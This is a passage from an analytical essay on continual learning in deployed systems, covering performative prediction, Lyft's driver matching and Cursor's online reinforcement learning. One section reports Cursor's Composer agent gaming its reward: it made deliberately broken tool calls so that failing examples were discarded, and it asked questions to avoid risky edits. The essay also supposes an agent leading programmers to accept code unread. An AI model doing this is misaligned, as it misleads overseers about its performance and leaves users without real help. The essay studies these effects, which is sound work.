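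It may also matter how the person came to be influenced. Diana might have signed up for the trainer on a good day, knowing she would resent it on bad ones, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. The reward functions in the 2024 model can't represent this difference directly, because they score the system's actions, not changes in a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people have preferences about such changes too. But a system could influence those preferences as well, so it would matter when people were asked about them.

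## What the distinction means for deployed systems

Anyone who runs a recommender or a fleet of robots must also decide whether the system should keep learning once it is in use. Usually, engineers train a policy, freeze it, and train a new one when performance has fallen too far. Behdin and colleagues call this *train-then-fix* and argue that an agent that still receives a reward signal after deployment should never stop learning. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi and colleagues worry about how the people and programs around a deployed system respond to it. Because of these responses, good results on historical data may not last, and a system that exploits those data harder may do worse.

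### The case against freezing

Behdin and colleagues start from the big world hypothesis. If the world is too complex for an agent to represent the best policy, or to find it with the time and data available, training always leaves room for improvement. As long as the agent keeps receiving rewards, it can use them to find where to improve. They call this situation *measurable deployment*. They borrow a definition from Abel and colleagues (2023), under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. This definition excludes a checkers program that has solved the game. Gazi and colleagues describe a less extreme exception: an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo with a frozen policy. It could practise in an accurate simulator, and the rules hardly changed between races.

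Behdin and colleagues' one experiment uses a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright by applying torque. In one version the hinge rusts, so friction grows over a run of 250,000 steps. One agent learned throughout, and every 30,000 steps the experimenters saved a copy of its policy and ran it without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner when there was no rust, but fell behind when there was, because they had never learned the larger torques that a stiff hinge requires.

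In the pendulum experiment, rust depends on time and not on the agent's actions, so the experiment tests only exogenous change. If the hinge instead wore faster the harder the agent pushed, the learner would respond to more friction with more torque, which would cause more friction. The adaptation that gives the learner its advantage in the original test would then speed up the damage, and a frozen policy with gentler torques might keep the pendulum working for longer.

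The argument also has a gap, because a particular learner may do better by stopping even if the best possible agent never stops learning. Behdin and colleagues tell operators to ask whether the system still receives rewards, whether its performance degrades without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers are yes, they say, a fixed policy gives up performance. All three answers are yes for the robot that ran every day and wore out its motors, yet it would have earned more reward with its policy frozen on walking. Operators also need to ask whether performance would have degraded under a different policy.

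Behdin and colleagues answer several objections, including that companies already adapt by retraining regularly. They accept that regular retraining can count as continual learning, but only if the system itself decides when and how to update, without waiting for engineers to notice a decline. Another objection is that varied training produces policies general enough to cope with whatever comes later. They reply that such training gives an agent a good start but can't cover everything a long deployment will bring. They limit their claim to systems with a reward signal that engineers can trust.

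The safety objection is harder to answer. Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before release, but a learner may develop behavior they never tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because it degrades as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. This works well enough for exogenous change. The fallback is less reassuring when the change is agent-induced, because engineers validated it on the floor as it was before the learner changed it, and switching policies doesn't undo those changes.

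### Lyft's drivers

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the driver matching at Lyft that Behdin and colleagues cite. The system keeps a running estimate, V, of what an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Leaving aside discounting and cancellations, it values a trip at the fare plus the change in V between the driver's current position and the destination. As a made-up example, suppose a driver is in an area where V is $190. A $20 trip to an area where V is $200 is valued at $30, while a $25 trip to an area where V is $150 is valued at −$15. Every few seconds, the system picks the set of matches with the highest total value and updates V from the results.

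In 2021, Lyft tested the system with switchback experiments in all its regions. The share of ride requests it could not match with a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

These figures compare the new system with Lyft's earlier matching algorithm, which didn't use reinforcement learning, so they combine the benefit of considering where a trip leaves the driver with the benefit of updating V in real time. Earlier ride-hailing systems already considered where a trip leaves the driver, using a V learned offline and kept fixed for about a week. Comparing Lyft's system with a copy that used the previous week's V would have shown how much continual learning adds, but Azagirre and colleagues report no such test. They do show that V changes with outside events.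 In Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce around New Year's Eve, V climbed above the previous week's level and returned to it within days.

There is less evidence on agent-induced change. In Lyft's model, a driver's own position is part of the state, but all drivers share one V, and each driver's state includes the others only through a summary of local supply and demand. If the system sends forty drivers to the airport, each will probably earn less there, and V has to fall to account for any crowding the summary doesn't capture, which real-time updates allow. The effect is mild, though, because it disappears once the drivers move on. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch between algorithms, and Lyft discarded the data around the switches. This kind of experiment can't detect slower responses, such as drivers changing where they wait or leaving for a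 competitor.

Lyft describes its system as the first documented ride-hailing matcher to learn in real time, although *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) makes a similar claim for its dispatch system. Uber has been more cautious. Its paper *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* calls live learning and experimentation challenging in this market because the decisions affect how people move and the algorithms have to be stable.

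### Cursor's suggestions

Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

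0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make one only if p is above 25%. Cursor releases an updated model to users and collects their responses for the next update, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions has hardly changed. If users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they now accept about 303 of 790. That leaves about 213 fewer unwanted suggestions to distract them, a benefit that comes mostly from the model learning when to show nothing.

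Again, the comparison is with an older model, not with a frozen copy of the new one. The short cycle also doesn't show that programmers' habits change every two hours, because Cursor's training method needs data from the current policy. Engineers would have to collect fresh data after every update even if users never changed. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they list agent-induced change at Cursor only as "implicit".

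A model could plausibly change how programmers use the tool, because those who see fewer bad suggestions may start to trust the rest and check them less. Cursor could test this by randomly assigning two groups of users different models for several months, then giving both groups the same model. If one group then accepted suggestions more readily, the earlier models must have changed users' behavior.

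### From "others respond" to "performance falls"

Trivedi and colleagues define the *train-test-deploy gap* of a policy π as

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

where J_train is its expected return under the historical rules and J_deploy is its expected return once others have responded to it. They describe three channels for these responses. People change their behaviour, as when writers adopt the phrases that auto-complete offers. Institutions change their rules, as universities did when plagiarism detectors and then AI writing tools arrived. Other algorithms adapt too, such as the tools that website owners use to climb search rankings after each change to the ranking method.

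An operator can't measure this gap by subtracting actual results from the forecast, because the difference also includes the effects of exogenous change, such as a hard winter.

The stronger claim is that optimisation is *self-undermining*: a small change to the policy that raises J_train lowers J_deploy. Let θ measure how aggressively the policy exploits historical patterns, and let ρ measure how strongly others respond. Then

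dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + (∂J_deploy/∂ρ) · (dρ/dθ)

The first term is the direct gain if nobody else changes, and the second is the effect of others' responses. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the total is negative if those responses harm the deployer and are large enough. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the responses are harmful, which is the point in question.

For example, if each extra unit of θ directly earns the deployer 1 and causes two units of response, the outcome depends on how each unit of response affects the deployer.

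| Effect of one unit of response | Total effect of one more unit of θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | Optimisation undermines itself |
| −0.2 | +0.6 | Returns are lower than forecast, but optimising harder still pays |
| +0.2 | +1.4 | Returns are higher than forecast |

People's responses to a deployed system are likely to be harmful when they gain what the deployer loses, as with search spammers or tax evaders. Their responses can help when their interests overlap with the deployer's. Car insurers that monitor driving may make their customers drive more carefully, which would reduce claims. Writers who accept the phrases autocomplete suggests produce text that is easier to predict. Warehouse staff may exploit a robot that always yields, but they may also learn its routes and keep out of its way.

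Some of Trivedi and colleagues' examples don't fit the claim that performance falls. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high earn more than they would under competition, and a recommender that polarises its users may get more clicks. In both cases, the deployer gains at the expense of customers or users. These examples support the paper's broader concern that a system can succeed at its task and still do harm. An operator who monitors only reward will miss that harm.

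### Responses that settle down

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough system could predict how others will respond. They answer that predictions change what people do, and that modelling people who are modelling the system leads to an endless regress. This is a serious difficulty in contests such as matching pennies, but a prediction that affects its own outcome can still come true.

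*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies cases in which the average outcome is s + βh, where h is the deployed prediction, s is the part that doesn't depend on h, and β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road, and the actual delay is 30 − 0.5h minutes because some drivers avoid the road when the predicted delay is long. A forecast of 30 minutes reduces the delay to 15. After retraining, the app forecasts 15 minutes, and the delay is 22.5. With further retraining, the forecasts go to 22.5, then 18.75, and eventually settle at 20, which matches the actual delay.

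Strong positive feedback is more dangerous. Suppose a platform promotes videos according to predicted viewing time, and a video predicted to be watched for h minutes is actually watched for 10 + 2h. Retraining from h = 0 then gives predictions of 10, 30, 70 and so on, growing without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty δ on large predictions can stop this, because it divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 3, the predictions settle at 5 minutes, far below the 20 minutes people actually watch. If the feedback is equally strong for all videos, the predictions can still be used for ranking, because their order reflects s, the viewing time without feedback (10 minutes here). If it differs between videos, even the order may be wrong. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) also favours such penalties because they take little computation and don't require anyone to know exactly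 how the data will shift.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside change. In round t, the data come from the mixture

(1 − α) · D(θ) + α · Pₜ

where θ now stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, and Pₜ is a part that may drift for outside reasons. A larger α weakens the feedback. If the bound on retraining error grows by a factor of 1.5 each round when all the data respond, it shrinks by a factor of 0.75 when only half do. But the stable model itself moves as Pₜ drifts, and the bound on the total loss grows with the distance it moves. In their credit-scoring simulation, applicants adjusted their details to improve their scores. A larger outside share made retraining do worse when that share fluctuated at random, and better when it stayed fixed.

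Feedback is harder to measure when both kinds of change occur together. With feedback alone, two updates are enough to calculate β. In the navigation example, the forecast first falls by 15 minutes and then rises by 7.5, so β is 7.5/(−15) = −0.5. But if roadworks add 6 minutes before the second update, the forecast rises by 13.5 and the same calculation gives −0.9. Lee and Zrnic suggest deploying two slightly different models at the same time, each to half of the population. This is an A/B test, so its result can be misleading if the two halves share a road.

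### Frozen policies still act

A policy keeps changing its environment after it is frozen. A robot with a frozen policy polishes the floor as fast as before, and rivals have more time to study a frozen pricing program. Freezing only stops the system from adapting to the changes it causes. That prevents adaptation that would strengthen the feedback loop or reveal a way to exploit it, but it also prevents useful adaptation.

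Continual learning has revealed such incentives at Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent, Composer, that Cursor updates as often as every five hours. The engineers originally discarded training examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that it was making fewer edits, the engineers corrected the reward, which was an agent-induced change in the rules because they were responding to Composer's behavior.

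Cursor's engineers argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulator, because people who want to get work done notice when the agent doesn't help. Both exploits took advantage of how Cursor calculated rewards, and neither required users to change. If an agent instead led programmers to accept code without reading it, they would be less likely to complain, which would weaken this check when Cursor needed it.

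Tests before release have a similar weakness. Cursor runs each new version of Composer on a set of benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't change in response to the model. Behdin and colleagues suggest deliberately disturbing the rewards, observations and rules during development. This is a good test for exogenous change, but it doesn't show how rivals or users would react. Trivedi and colleagues call for *dynamic evaluation*, in which the system faces simulated or real participants who adapt to it. Its designers have to decide how these participants learn, how deeply they model the system and which long-run outcome to measure. They also have to make the scores comparable between systems. According to Trivedi and colleagues, no existing method meets all these requirements.

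A small pilot can mislead as well. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a sample can confirm a model's predictions even when the wider population's behavior makes them false. A side street may be a fast route for the 100 drivers in a pilot but not for 10,000 after release. Waiting for problems to appear in the data is also risky. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that feedback effects may become visible only after long use, and that some groups can disappear from the training data. Operators therefore need to record who has stopped using the system as well as how current users behave.

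An operator seldom knows at the start whether a change is exogenous, agent-induced or hybrid. It is safer to assume that it is hybrid, because the system's own actions can't be recovered later if they weren't logged. If the change turns out to be exogenous, logging them will have wasted little effort.

| | Exogenous change | Agent-induced change | Hybrid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to log | Dates and outside conditions, such as weather, season and demand | The policy in force, each action and its probability, total past use, and who has left | Both sets of records, plus results from sites or periods with a randomly chosen alternative policy |
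| What to test before release | Replays of past records, and simulations of rare or sudden changes | Participants who adapt to the system, then a trial at separate sites that lasts long enough for responses to appear | Two policies under the same outside conditions, at sites that don't affect each other |
| When retraining helps | Change is slow enough for recent data to stay useful, or old conditions return and the system still remembers them | Responses are weak or fade, or the training accounts for later effects of today's actions | Outside drift is slow, and much of the data doesn't respond to the system |
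| When retraining harms | Rules change faster than new data arrive, or the system forgets conditions that will return | The action that looks best today causes lasting damage, or rewards rise because users have changed for the worse | The system mistakes its own damage for outside drift and adapts in a way that adds to it |
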